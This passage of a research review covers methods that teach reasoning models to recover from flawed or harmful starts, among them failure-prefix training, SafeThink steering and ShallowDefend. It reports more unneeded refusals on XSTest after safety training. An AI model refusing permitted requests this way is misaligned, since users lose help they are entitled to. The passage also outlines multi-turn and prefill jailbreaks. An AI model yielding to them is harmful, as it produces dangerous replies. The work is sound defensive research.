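*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* applies the same idea to problems that a model nearly always solves. The training signal from a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of solving it. The square root is 0.22 for p = 0.95 and 0.5 for p = 0.5. With p = 0.95, 16 attempts all succeed 44% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. Starting the model from the beginning of a failed attempt makes the problem harder and restores the signal.

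The researchers had a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters attempt each of 7,500 training problems 128 times. They chose 2,147 problems that it had solved 121 to 127 times and took one failed attempt at each. They cut each failed attempt at the point where the model's chance of still reaching the right answer was closest to 50%, and used the part before the cut as the start of new attempts.

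Ordinary RL on these problems barely changed average accuracy on five benchmarks, from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training from the failed beginnings raised it to 44.5%, about as high as training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty (44.0%). Training from the first half of every failed attempt, without measuring the chance of success, gave 44.3%.

Accuracy still fell as the researchers gave the models more of a failed attempt to continue, but it fell more slowly after this training. The next table shows accuracy on 131 problems that every tested model solved only some of the time. Each model continued its own earlier attempts.

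| Training | From scratch | After 30% of a failed attempt | After 30% of a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary RL, same problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary RL, medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed beginnings, cut near 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed beginnings, cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

The gap between the last two columns measures persistence. It is 32 points without training, 36 after ordinary RL on medium problems, and 16 to 19 after training on failed beginnings. The new training roughly halves persistence, but it makes the model benefit less from a good beginning. Every supplied beginning in training was wrong, so the model may have learned partly to rely less on whatever it has already written.

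RECAP could have the same side effect, because all its supplied reasoning is also flawed. A model could earn many of the rewards by always reversing the direction of that reasoning. The prompts without supplied reasoning discourage this, because the model often has to continue its own good start. Including some correct beginnings might help, although Peng and colleagues' test of safe reasoning shows that a model learns little about recovering from flawed reasoning if it trains only on correct beginnings.

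The mathematics study also supports replacing old beginnings. With the original set, accuracy stopped improving after 600 training steps. When the researchers collected new failures from the improved model and continued training on them, average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 45.0%. This gain is small, and the study tested only one model.

### Correcting the first steps at run time

A program can also correct a bad start while the model is writing, with no further training. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, SafeThink, tested on six open reasoning models that process images and text. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step. When a score falls below a threshold, the program discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model write the step again.

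Correcting only the first one to three steps produced most of the improvement. The average harmful-response rate across the models tested fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark stayed at about 63.5%. A request counted as a failure if any of three responses was harmful. Responses took about 0.3 seconds longer on average in the five models with published timings.

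The wording of the inserted phrase mattered. "Wait, think again" and similar phrases that don't mention safety did not bring the reasoning above the threshold. This fits the weak effect of "wait" on failed mathematics solutions. But Ghosal and colleagues developed the candidate phrases on 500 examples from the four benchmarks they later used for testing, so the inserted phrase may work less well on other attacks.

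Ghosal and colleagues sampled up to 20 next steps from an unsafe state and kept the one with the highest safety score, but on average even that score stayed below the threshold. With the inserted phrase, two samples were enough to reach it. If safe continuations are this rare without the phrase, RL that starts from the same state may have none to reward. Inserting the phrase could supply the first successful examples, but Ghosal and colleagues did not use it for training.

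Like reset tokens, SafeThink works only when the developer controls the system, and it also depends on the safety model's accuracy.

### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend* trains the model to describe the user's intent, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. As its KL profile showed, safety is still concentrated in a short stretch of text, but that stretch is now the assessment and decision rather than the first few tokens. The simplest version of the reward checks only that the decision matches the known type of conversation and that a reply follows.

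The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Across five sets of such conversations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies 59.9% of the time originally, 66.3% when told to use the format, and 90.4% after training. Qwen3-8B's rates were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. Unneeded refusals on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Removing the decision from the format and training the model to write only an assessment and a reply reduced safety more than any other design change tested.

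They also tested the models with the decision written for them. Even the untrained models replied safely after a forced decision to refuse. When the forced decision was to comply, the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained ones stayed much safer. So training had also affected the reply after the decision.

This protection was limited when the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. A few prefilled tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model resisted longer but became less safe as the prefill grew, and the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version. ShallowDefend makes a good decision more likely, and the model then tends to follow that decision, but the training does much less to teach the model to abandon a harmful reply that has already begun.

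### Cost, unfamiliar errors and larger models

These experiments show that RL can teach small open models to recover. The largest model that any of them trained had 14 billion parameters.

Training models with 7 or 8 billion parameters this way takes a moderate amount of computing. A typical Self-ReSET run took about 150 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. RECAP can train one model on flawed reasoning from another. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on reasoning from a small Llama model, the results were nearly the same as with reasoning from a Qwen model. Collecting a model's own rare failures takes more computing. The mathematics study generated 3.3 billion tokens to find them and another 1.9 billion to choose where to cut them, though its authors estimate that simpler procedures would need less than a fifth as many.

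Learning to recover from some errors only partly helps a model recover from unfamiliar ones. On five jailbreak tests that it hadn't trained on, Llama-8B's safety scores were between 52% and 71% with ordinary RL and between 79% and 88% with RECAP. But a model trained to recover can still fail to detect harmful intent that builds up gradually behind harmless-looking steps. When Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning, the distilled Qwen-7B gave safe answers in only 23.5% of cases and the distilled Llama-8B in 37%, even after Self-ReSET. With the reproduced RECAP, the figures were 2% and 10.5%.

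None of these papers reports using its method to train a leading commercial model. Stronger models have more to gain from practice on bad beginnings, but such beginnings are also harder to collect from them. If a model almost never starts to comply with harmful requests, Self-ReSET's store of bad beginnings stays nearly empty and training goes back to plain prompts. Difficult jailbreaks could help fill the store.

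Borrowed reasoning is always available, but a strong model may recognize that it didn't write it, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Such a model could learn to correct inserted text while still continuing its own mistakes. RECAP improved resistance to jailbreaks even when no reasoning was supplied, which suggests that this was not a serious problem in the small models, but larger ones might behave differently.
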